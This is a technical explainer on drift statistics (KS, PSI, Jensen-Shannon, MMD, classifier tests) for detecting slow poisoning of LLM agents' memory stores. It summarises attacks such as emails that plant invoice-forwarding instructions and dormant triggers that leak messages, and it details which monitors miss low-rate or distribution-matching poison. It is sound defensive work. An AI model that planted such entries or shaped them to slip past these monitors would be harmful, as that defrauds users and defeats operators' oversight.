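# Drift statistics for monitoring model outputs and memory stores: Kolmogorov-Smirnov, PSI and Jensen-Shannon tests against slow poisoning

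## What is monitored and what slow poisoning is

Drift monitoring compares recent data from a running system with older data that its operators regard as normal, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Teams that run language models apply it to the text the models produce and to the notes kept by agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. They mostly use three statistics. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, the Population Stability Index (PSI) compares the shares of data that fall into each of a set of bins, and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far two distributions lie from their average. All three have difficulty detecting slow poisoning, in which someone adds harmful material a little at a time.

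Suppose a company runs an agent for its accounts department. The agent reads supplier email, drafts replies and sends invoices. After each session it saves a few notes, such as a customer's preferred invoice format, a supplier's new address or the steps that settled a dispute. It saves about 1,000 notes a week. At the end of the first week of April, the security team compares that week's notes with the 13,000 from January to March. An outsider may have planted some of the new notes, and the team wants to know whether the comparison would show it.

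### How a stored note reaches a later session

The database that holds these notes is the agent's memory store. The model doesn't change between sessions, so whatever the agent seems to have learned about a customer is in the store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, describes a cycle of two operations. Before a session, the system retrieves entries that match the user's request and places them next to the request in the model's input. After the session, it writes a record of what happened to the store. Depending on the product, it may also extract facts from the record, rewrite it or link it to older entries.

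Many systems find matching entries with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system embeds the request, computes its similarity to every stored note and gives the k best matches to the model. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes this basic form of retrieval. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) attacks an agent that also retrieves the k best keyword matches and uses both sets. Each of its records pairs a past request with the steps the agent took, and the agent imitates the steps it retrieves because it treats them as earlier successes. The agent keeps no record of where an entry came from.

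Retrieval selects entries by their closeness to the request, so an entry that is very rare in the store can still be common in what the agent reads. One planted note among the 14,000 in the example makes up 0.007% of the store. If k is 5 and the note lies close to requests about sending invoices, it makes up a fifth of the material retrieved for each of those requests. Srivastava and He found that a small number of poisoned records could account for a large fraction of what their agent retrieved on ordinary work.

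Poisoning, in this setting, means planting harmful entries in the data that a system reads or learns from. The attacker rarely needs access to the database. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that obeys the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the model's input. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates the same route into the long-term memory of an Amazon Bedrock agent.

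The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers this under ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. The category is one of ten in the list that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry explains that the issue is persistence and gives the example of MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After a developer copied a code repository and approved the installation of a package, malicious content reached the agent's persistent memory, where it could influence behaviour across projects and reboots. Anthropic closed the path that Cisco had reported. MemoryTrap poisoned the memory in a single step, but the category also covers slow poisoning,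 which builds up over months and is the hardest kind for drift monitors to detect.

### The terms of a comparison

In the accounts department, the reference sample is the n = 13,000 notes from January to March, which the team takes as normal. The current window is the m = 1,000 notes from the first week of April. The team turns each note into a number, such as its length in words or the distance of its embedding from the average embedding, and computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the two sets of numbers. Suppose the KS statistic is 0.048.

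That figure means little by itself because two batches of clean notes also differ. The team therefore needs the null distribution, which describes the values the statistic takes by chance when nothing has changed. A simple way to estimate it is to draw 1,000 notes at random from the reference sample, treat them as a mock week and compare them with the remaining 12,000. Repeating this 1,000 times and recording the statistic each time gives a fair approximation. If 28 of the mock weeks reach 0.048 or more, the p-value is about 0.028. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large when nothing has changed. People often misread it as the probability that the notes are clean, which would depend on how common poisoning is.

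The team also has to decide when to act. If it raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.01, about one clean week in a hundred will set off the alarm. With one check a week, this false-alarm rate leads to a wasted investigation roughly every two years. This week's p-value of 0.028 is above the threshold, so it does not raise an alarm.

Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a given change is present. To estimate it, the team can build a mock week by mixing 50 harmless notes, written to resemble planted ones, into 950 clean notes, then run the test and repeat this many times. If 400 of 1,000 trials raise the alarm, the power against that change is 40%, and the monitor misses it in six weeks out of ten. Power depends on the change, so the same monitor may catch 200 planted notes almost every time but almost never catch 10.

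When a test has low power, a week without an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing was planted. If the team initially thought there was a 10% chance that the week contained 50 planted notes, and the test has 40% power to detect them and a 1% false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 6%.

### Poison as a mixture

To say how much poison a monitor would miss, one needs a way of writing down the amount. Let P be the distribution of the measured quantity among clean notes and Q its distribution among planted ones. If a fraction ε of the current window is poison, the notes in the window follow the mixture

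(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The number ε is the contamination fraction. Srivastava and He similarly describe the attacked memory as the union of a benign set of records and a malicious one.

Suppose 4% of clean notes mention payment details, every planted note does, and ε is 1%. The expected share in the window is then 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 100%, or 4.96%. In a week of 1,000 notes, the team would expect about 50 such notes instead of 40. Chance alone typically moves the count by six or so in either direction, so 50 would not look very unusual.

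Subtracting P from the mixture leaves ε(Q − P), so no share can move by more than ε, however extreme the planted notes are. For example, 1% of poison shifts any proportion in the window by at most one percentage point. If planted notes have the same distribution as clean ones on the quantity the team measures, the difference is zero at every ε, and no amount of that data will reveal the poison. A monitor's minimum detectable contamination is the smallest ε it detects with a stated power at a stated false-alarm rate, and this figure has to be reported with a description of Q.

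The shape of Q also matters to other defences. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish attacks that inject single corrupted items from attacks that inject a coherent cluster. Outlier filters may catch single items when there are few of them, but drift detectors do not react to them. A coherent cluster gets past outlier filters and can trigger the drift detector. The paper is about data stream classifiers, but the distinction applies fairly well to notes too.

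The poisoned fraction of the window is easily confused with the poisoned fraction of the store. Ten planted notes are 1% of the week's 1,000 but only 0.07% of the 14,000 in the database, so testing the whole store each week dilutes the poison. The formula also assumes that poison does not affect the clean notes, which can be false in an agent. Yang and colleagues observed poison spreading in all five memory systems they tested. Later sessions created new entries that contained the planted content, or rewrote harmless ones to include it. In such a system, ε can keep growing after the attacker has stopped.

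### Three patterns over time

Slow poisoning means adding harmful entries at a low or gradually rising rate, so that no single window looks unusual. In the simplest case, the rate is low and constant. If someone plants ten notes a week and ε stays at 1%, the store holds 260 of them after half a year. After the first week, each window resembles the one before it, so there is no change to notice. Reading the entries one by one may not help much either. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that an agent with a cluster of subtly biased memories may change its behaviour long before any single entry trips a safety classifier. Distributional tests are appealing in good part because they assess many entries together.

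The rate of poisoning may also rise over time. Korycki and Krawczyk define incremental drift as a mixture (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁ of an old and a new distribution, where α rises linearly from 0 at time t₁ to 1 at time t₂. A slow poisoner raises α in the same way but stops well short of 1. If ε rises from 0 to 5% over 26 weeks, each weekly window contains about two more planted notes than the last, too small a change for anyone to notice. In the final week, 50 of the 1,000 new notes are planted, and the store holds about 675 planted notes in total. The detection delay, which is the number of observations between the start of the change and the alarm, matters here because each week of delay adds more poison than the week before.

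In the third pattern, one or a few entries lie dormant until a particular query retrieves them. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in an email assistant's memory with a single crafted email. The instruction stayed inactive until the user brought up a sensitive subject such as taxes or health, and then the agent sent the user's message to the attacker. Some of the planted memories still worked after 100 harmless sessions. Similarity search alone can cause such a delay. In an example from *Zombie Agents*, an entry planted during a shopping task may not be retrieved while the user books flights, because the embeddings are too far apart. *DriftGuard* (2026) mentions an attack that splits the harmful content into fragments that are each innocuous when read alone.

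For the team in the example, a dormant entry means that ε is 0.1% in one week and zero in all the others. A monitor on the agent's outputs cannot detect the entry until it is triggered. Lin and colleagues note that this can happen days or weeks after the entry is planted, so a check on any single exchange misses either the planting or the triggering.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, uses "sleeper" in a second sense, for a writer that behaves well for a long time, earns trust, and only then begins to plant entries. He considers this the hardest kind of memory poisoning to detect. In this sense, the source is what lies dormant, and once it becomes active its entries may follow any of the patterns above.

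### Why benign drift looks the same

Most changes in an agent's notes have innocent causes. For example, the company may sign up customers in another country, users may ask more about tax when the tax year ends, or the vendor may release a model version that writes longer notes. Such changes can shift a detector's baseline. *SpecGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for hidden triggers in language models, found that the detector's signal had different normal values on chat, maths problems, code and summaries, so a threshold set on one kind of traffic could be badly wrong for another.

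A drift statistic cannot separate benign drift from poisoning by itself. If a new group of customers accounts for 1% of the week's notes, the window again follows (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is now the distribution of the customers' notes. The statistic takes two lists of numbers, such as note lengths or distances from the average embedding, and returns one number. If the customers' notes and the planted notes have the same values, the result is the same. Collecting more notes gives a more precise estimate of the size of the difference but doesn't show who caused it.

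Korycki and Krawczyk reached the same conclusion about the detectors of their day, which measure how far two distributions differ without analysing the content of the new data. They propose a trainable detector built to resist corrupted items. It assumes that attacks come in periods and make up a small part of the stream, while genuine change becomes increasingly common. Under these assumptions, the detector could mistake a small new customer group for an attack, or a kind of poisoning that a patient attacker gradually increases for genuine change.

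Some direct evidence comes from another field. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a standard drift detector on a classifier for networks of connected devices while the classifier was under poisoning attack. Only a small fraction of the detected drifts coincided with poisoning, and the paper warns against treating a drift as proof of an attack. Missing a real attack is just as possible. In fraud detection, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), attackers adapt to keep the statistical profile of legitimate transactions (the case in which Q equals P), so detectors that examine only the inputs miss them.

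*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), a paper on classifiers, lists three features that distinguish adversarial drift: only the malicious items change, the change depends on the model in use, and the change is meant to defeat that model. Comparing two sets of note lengths cannot show any of these. The team would have to know which notes are malicious, or at least who wrote them and what they make the agent do. It can also measure something closer to the harm, such as the share of notes that redirect a payment. That would rule out many innocent explanations but not all, since suppliers sometimes do change banks.

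## Choosing what to measure

All three statistics compare distributions of a single number or category, so the accounts team has to reduce each text to one of these before comparing two batches. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) notes that classical tests such as KS are efficient only on one-dimensional data.

Reducing text to a measurement such as word count discards information, so two different populations of text can look identical afterwards. No reduction can make them more different than they were, but a well-chosen one makes poison easier to detect because it removes variation unrelated to the attack.

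### Features of outputs

The easiest feature to compute is the length of a reply in words. It shifts readily when a vendor releases a wordier model, but it doesn't measure content. If a planted note makes the agent replace the company's account number on an invoice with a fraudster's, the invoice's length stays the same.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the agent declines. It rises if poison makes the agent refuse legitimate work. The planted instruction to forward invoices does not change the rate, because it does harm when the agent complies. The rate also does not capture any differences among the replies that are not refusals, and these are usually the great majority.

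A grader, usually a second language model, measures the harm more directly. It scores each reply against a written rubric, for example from 1 to 5 on whether the reply follows the company's payment policy. The scores reflect only the criteria in the rubric. They can also drift when the vendor updates the grader, even if the replies haven't changed, so it's worth periodically re-scoring a stored batch of old replies with the current grader.

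An agent's tool calls are often more informative than its prose. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 calls in a normal week, 300 of which send email. If a planted note makes it forward 100 invoices in separate messages, email's share of the calls rises from 15% to 19%. Call frequencies omit the order of the calls and their arguments, including who receives the email, so an agent that sends the usual number of emails to the wrong people looks normal. The team can recover some of this information by counting a narrower category, such as emails to addresses not on the customer list.

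The last feature comes from inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, average the logarithms of these probabilities over the L tokens of a reply:

s = (1/L) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens, prompt)

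Dividing by L keeps long replies from scoring low just because they are long. Custers and Aslansefat warn that s does not measure the probability of being correct, since a model can assign a high probability to a fluent but wrong answer. Averaging also hides single unlikely tokens. If all 200 tokens of a reply have probability 0.8, then exp(s) is 0.80. If one of them, perhaps part of an unfamiliar account number, has probability 0.001, exp(s) falls only to about 0.77. The lowest token probability in each reply would expose that token, but rare names and typing errors would make this measure much noisier.

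### Features of embeddings

Embeddings retain more of a text's meaning than word counts do, but one embedding may contain 1,536 numbers, which the team still has to reduce to one. The same model must embed both samples, or the comparison will mostly measure the difference between models.

One option is to measure each note's distance to the centroid, the average embedding of the reference sample. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a study of poisoned document collections, scores each document x by 1 − cos(eₓ, ē), where eₓ is its embedding and ē is the centroid. The KS statistic can be applied to the distances of all the notes in a window. These distances contain no information about direction, so notes about tax and notes about parking can be equally far from the centroid, and one group can replace the other without changing the distribution. Planted notes on the company's everyday business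 may be no further from the centroid than genuine ones.

Principal components, the directions along which the reference embeddings vary most, preserve some information about direction. The team can record each note's position along the first ten, say, and discard the rest. This works well if poison moves notes along those ten directions, but it can miss poison that moves them in a direction along which clean notes hardly vary, because the method discards such directions.

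The team can also measure each new note's highest similarity to any of the past week's requests. Retrieval uses the same similarity, so a cluster of new notes unusually close to common requests deserves attention. The measure misses notes designed to match a request nobody has made yet, and it also shifts when users start asking about something else.

Cluster shares, the proportion of notes in each cluster, suit PSI and the JS divergence. The team sorts the reference embeddings into, for example, 20 clusters, fixes their centres, assigns each new note to the nearest centre and compares the new shares with the reference shares. It can then see which subject has grown. The method ignores differences between notes in the same cluster, so a false note about a supplier's bank details is counted with the genuine ones.

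Finally, the team could run a separate KS test on each of the 1,536 dimensions. This retains the distribution of every coordinate, but running so many tests requires a stricter threshold for each one, which lowers power. The separate tests also ignore how the dimensions vary together, so they can't detect a shift that changes only those relationships.

### Changes that no single feature shows

Suppose the team records whether each note concerns a payment and whether it came from staff or from outside email. The team compares 1,000 reference notes with 1,000 new ones.

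| Kind of note | Reference sample | Current window |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, from staff | 400 | 100 |
| Payment, from outside email | 100 | 400 |
| Other subject, from staff | 100 | 400 |
| Other subject, from outside email | 400 | 100 |

In both samples, 500 notes concern payments and 500 come from staff, so all three statistics are exactly zero when computed on either feature alone. Yet the correlation between the two features has changed from +0.6 to −0.6, and most payment notes now come from outside the company, which the team would want to know.

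The team can easily fix this case by treating the four rows as one category with four values, which shows the share of payment notes from outside email rising from 10% to 40%. But 50 yes-or-no features form 1,225 pairs, and someone has to guess which pairs matter. Two methods compare all the features jointly.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two items are. It compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. In the squared form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use, with x and x′ drawn from one population and y and y′ from the other,

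MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Let k be 1 when two notes fall in the same row of the table and 0 otherwise. Two reference notes then match with probability 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.34, and so do two new notes. A reference note and a new one match with probability 4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. The MMD is 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36, a large difference.

The result depends heavily on the kernel, however. If k instead counts the features on which two notes agree, all three averages equal 1 and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel has the same weakness. It counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token, so it misses a change that affects only how tokens combine. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kernel can give an MMD of zero for different distributions, but they chose it because it needed the fewest samples. A kernel that counts only exact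 matches would detect any difference given enough samples, but a small sample of long replies may contain no exact matches.

For embeddings, DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for monitoring data, recommends MMD with a kernel that falls off smoothly with distance. The user must choose how fast it falls off, and the computation grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 13,000 reference notes with 1,000 new ones involves about 98 million pairs, so the team would probably test a random subset of the reference notes.

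The second method trains a classifier to tell the samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the items in one sample 0 and those in the other 1, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If the two populations are the same, the classifier can only guess, and with equal sample sizes its accuracy on n_te test items is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n_te). In the payment example, a classifier that uses the two features in combination would reach 80% accuracy, while a plain logistic regression, which adds the evidence from each feature separately, would stay at 50%.

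In an experiment on conference papers from different subfields, with between 138 and 394 test items, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's neural-network classifier achieved a power of 1.00 in all five comparisons, while the standard MMD test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. But those samples differed throughout, whereas slow poisoning changes only a small part of a sample. If 5% of the current window is poison, even a classifier that recognised every planted note would average at most 52.5% accuracy, because it would still have to guess about the others. With 1,000 test notes and a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about 53.7%, so most such windows would not trigger an alarm.

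Part of the problem is that the notes used for training cannot also count towards the test, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic with low power. DataEval's version uses cross-validation, which rotates the training and test parts, so it trains several classifiers for each comparison. The classifier has one practical advantage over MMD, which is that the team can read the notes it most confidently assigns to the new week. Any planted notes may well be near the top of that list.

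### The whole store, recent writes and retrieved entries

The team must also decide which entries to measure. Suppose a larger agent writes 500 entries a week and has 50,000 in its store. If 50 of this week's entries are poison, they make up 10% of the week's writes but only 0.1% of the store. The difference to be detected is therefore up to a hundred times larger in the week's writes than in the whole store.

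Recent writes are therefore the natural place to look for new poison. The log of writes should include rewritten entries as well as new ones, given the spread that Yang and colleagues observed. A week-by-week comparison still misses poison added at a constant rate. Comparing the whole store with a snapshot from before the attack could reveal it, since half a year at 50 entries a week would leave 1,300 planted entries among 63,000, or about 2%. However, ordinary business would also have changed the store in that time.

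Retrieved entries are what the agent reads. If it retrieves five entries per query and one planted entry fills one of those slots in 10% of queries, that entry makes up 10% × 1/5 = 2% of retrieved items, a thousand times its share of the store. A planted entry that no query has triggered yet won't appear among retrieved items, so a monitor on retrievals cannot replace one on writes.

Tests on retrievals should also account for repeated items. In 1,000 queries, the planted entry makes up 100 of the 5,000 retrieved items, but these are 100 copies of one text. A test that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms, because any popular new entry, such as a genuine list of holiday closing dates, has the same effect. The null distribution is more realistic when the mock weeks are built from whole queries, taken from different weeks where possible.

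Thornton uses retrievals differently, scoring each document by the share of its retrievals that come from sensitive rather than benign queries. A document retrieved 18 times for questions about bypassing a login and twice for anything else scores 0.9. Thornton tested this score on a collection of security questions and on Wikipedia articles, and reports that it gave a stronger signal across the two than static properties such as distance to the centroid. He describes the detection work as exploratory. In an accounts department, honest notes about bank details would also score high, so the team would have to compare the scores with those of earlier notes on the same subject.

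### Live traffic and replayed prompts

Outputs from live traffic can change when the mix of requests changes. Suppose an agent refuses 20% of requests about tax and 2% of all others. If tax questions go from 10% to 20% of requests, the refusal rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6% although the agent behaves as before. The team can remove this effect by replaying a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and comparing the replies with earlier ones.

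Most of the evidence on replay comes from tests of whether a company has quietly changed the model it sells. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each of two sources. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were watermarked or stored at lower numerical precision. In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, at less than $1 per audit. Prompts that asked for code or for help with a task exposed more discrepancies than the Wikipedia passages, so the choice of prompts affects what replay can find.

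Log-probabilities make replay much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token of output and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over several requests. The researchers tested it on 290 altered versions of five models, some changed by only one step of further training. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one (0.5 is guessing). Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly monitoring instead of $146.

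In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the method found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers knows how many were real. Two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit by using prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model can then change which token it outputs. Five such prompts, sampled three times each, gave an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 live endpoints, and one of these changes matched an entry in the provider's public changelog.

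Small changes can still take a while to detect. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, embed the replies to fixed prompts and compare them using energy distance, a close relative of MMD. Each check takes 800 short requests. Their monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower precision at the next check. When they lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0.6, it took 18 checks to detect the change.

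A replay alarm doesn't establish that someone has replaced the model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 current models to choose from short lists of options, so that each reply fell into a category. An audit of 250 requests separated nearly all pairs of models and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. But for some models, a minor change to the settings or to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, often triggered a rejection. Miao and colleagues also caution that a dishonest service could recognise audit requests and treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

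These results don't carry over directly to a poisoned memory. Retraining a model or storing it at lower precision typically alters all its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so even the single letter "x" can reveal the change. A planted note leaves the weights alone and affects only the requests that retrieve it. The accounts team would need to replay realistic requests about invoices, new payees and tax through the agent's normal retrieval system, with memory writing turned off. Running each request twice with the same model, once with today's store and once with a trusted older copy, would show how much of the difference comes from the store. The dormant instructions that Piet and colleagues planted would show up in this test only if a prompt touched on the right subject.

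## Computing the three statistics

The accounts team could compute all three statistics by hand once it has reduced each text to a number or a category. Suppose a grader scores each of the agent's replies from 1 to 10 on how well it follows the company's payment policy. The reference sample is 10,000 replies from January to March, and the current window is 1,000 replies from the first week of April. The table gives the share of replies with each score, the cumulative shares used to compute the KS statistic, and the amount each score adds to PSI and the JS divergence.

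| Score | Reference share | Current share | Reference, cumulative | Current, cumulative | Gap | PSI term | JS term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02197 | 0.00262 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00405 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00288 | 0.00036 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
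| 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.00061 | 0.00008 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.00191 | 0.00024 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.00057 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | | | | | D = 0.04 | 0.0320 | 0.0039 |

The share of replies scoring 1 to 3 has risen from 6% to 10%, with a corresponding drop in scores of 7 to 9. The JS divergence is the smallest of the three results, but they are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared.

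### The KS statistic

The empirical cumulative distribution of a sample, F(x), is the share of its values that are x or less. In the reference sample F(3) is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06, and in the current window it is 0.10. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|, over all values of x.

Here D is 0.04, and the gap stays that size from score 3 to score 6. D is twice the largest change at any single score because the increases at scores 1, 2 and 3 add up. The statistic is named after the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov. *Algorithms (Two-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test)*, a software manual page, credits Smirnov with the distribution that the two-sample version approaches as the samples grow. The function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, also returns where the largest gap occurs and which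 sample's curve is higher there, which helps the team decide which replies to read.

D depends only on the order of the values, so it stays the same if the team replaces every score with its square or its logarithm. D is also the same whether the team records a note's distance from the centroid as 1 minus the cosine or as an angle. PSI and JS can change when the scale changes if the bins have equal widths, because equal-width bins on a logarithmic scale, for example, group the notes differently.

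D also doesn't need bins, since the program can check the gap at every observed value. Some tools use bins anyway to save memory. According to its documentation, *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, the open-source monitoring library NannyML by default keeps the raw reference values if there are fewer than 10,000. Otherwise it sorts them into quantile bins, which each hold about the same number of reference values. Measuring the gap only at the bin edges can make D too small, by at most the share of the reference sample in one bin. With 100 quantile bins, that error is at most 0.01.

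SciPy's test assumes a continuous distribution, in which ties almost never occur, but 2,200 of the reference replies share a score of 8. D is still meaningful if the program counts all the replies with a given score before measuring the gap. However, the standard p-values are no longer exact, so it is safer to compute them from the mock weeks described earlier.

Categories are harder to handle with KS because D depends on their order, and they have no natural one. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of customers who apply to a bank at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. Suppose email and payments each gain 10 percentage points as a share of the agent's tool calls, while calendar and search each lose 10. D is 0.1 if the tools are listed alphabetically and 0.2 if email and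 payments come first. PSI and JS give the same result in any order, so they are the better choice for tool calls.

NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* calls the KS test insensitive to changes in the tails, the extreme values at either end. This is true for some kinds of change but not others. Suppose the 1% of notes farthest from the centroid move twice as far away and nothing else changes. The two curves coincide up to the 99th percentile, and beyond it both lie between 0.99 and 1, so D cannot exceed 0.01 however far those notes move.

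Adding new notes to the tail has a different effect. With P for the clean notes and Q for the new ones, as before, the window differs from P by ε(Q − P), so D equals ε times the KS statistic between P and Q, ignoring sampling noise. That statistic is 1 if all the new notes lie beyond the farthest clean one and 1/2 if they all lie at the clean median, so a 5% addition gives a D of 0.05 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. NannyML's description fits a rearrangement of existing extremes, but it would mislead a team that expects an attacker to add unusual notes.

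### PSI and its origin in credit scoring

Write rᵢ for the share of the reference sample in bin i and cᵢ for the share of the current window. Then

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) ln(cᵢ / rᵢ).

For a score of 1, this gives (0.03 − 0.01) × ln 3 = 0.0220, more than two thirds of the total. The share of score 8 also changes by two percentage points but contributes only 0.0019. The contributions differ because the logarithm depends on the ratio, and the share of score 1 tripled from 1% while that of score 8 fell by about a tenth from 22%. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so an increase in one bin cannot cancel a decrease in another.

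PSI is closely related to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another:

KL(c‖r) = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / rᵢ).

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. For the grader scores, KL(c‖r) is 0.0182 and KL(r‖c) is 0.0138. Multiplying out a PSI term gives cᵢ ln(cᵢ/rᵢ) − rᵢ ln(cᵢ/rᵢ), and the second part equals + rᵢ ln(rᵢ/cᵢ). Summed over the bins, therefore,

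PSI = KL(c‖r) + KL(r‖c).

The example confirms this, since 0.0182 + 0.0138 = 0.0320. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* that this sum is the Jeffreys divergence from information theory.

The name PSI comes from lending. Banks use scorecards to estimate the probability that a customer will default, which du Pisanie and colleagues say usually means missing three payments in twelve months. A bank has to wait a year to learn whether its estimates were right, but in the meantime it can check whether recent applicants still resemble the people whose data it used to build the scorecard. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this comparison between a historical development sample and a recent one whose outcomes are typically still unknown. Similarly, the accounts team may not learn for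 months whether a note has done any harm.

du Pisanie and colleagues call PSI the most widely used measure for this purpose and cite textbooks by Lewis and Siddiqi, which are also where many teams' cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 come from. Credit analysts also use the formula under a second name. When it compares the borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted, they call the result the information value and use it to decide which facts about a customer belong in the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the two formulas are identical. PSI has since spread well beyond banking. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists it with "Jeffreys divergence" as a synonym.

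### How the bins change the answer

Grader scores take only ten values, but note lengths and distances have to be binned, and PSI depends on the bins chosen. Merging the ten scores into five pairs (1–2, 3–4 and so on) lowers PSI from 0.032 to 0.025, and merging them into two halves (1–5 and 6–10) lowers it to 0.010. Merging bins can never raise PSI, because it can only hide differences between the distributions.

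The position of the bin edges matters as much as their number. With two bins, a cut between scores 1 and 2 gives a PSI of 0.022, a cut between 5 and 6 gives 0.010, and a cut between 9 and 10 gives exactly zero, because 12% of replies scored 10 in both periods. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, considers PSI undesirable partly for this reason and proposes a version without bins.

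Very fine bins hold few observations each, so chance alone produces larger PSI values. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend using bins with equal numbers of reference values, keeping at least five expected observations per bin in both samples, and checking the result with several bin counts. They describe 10 to 20 bins as typical in credit risk.

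Software packages follow different rules. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* sets out a procedure for continuous measurements:

1. Sort the reference values from highest to lowest.
2. Fill each bin with about 10% of them, keeping equal values together.
3. If the last bin has less than half the intended number, merge it with the one before.
4. Count the current values in the same bins and compute PSI.

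These steps put the grader scores into seven bins, because scores 1 to 3 share one bin and scores 4 and 5 share another. PSI is then 0.024. If the team instead treats the scores as categories in Minitab, each score gets its own bin and PSI is 0.032 again.

*Data Distribution Visualization*, from the monitoring software vendor Arize, describes another binning scheme. Eight central bins, each a third of a standard deviation wide, surround the median, and two wider bins cover the ends. For bell-shaped data, each end bin holds about 9% of the values. Because PSI depends on the bins, two dashboards that use different schemes can correctly report different PSIs for the same week.

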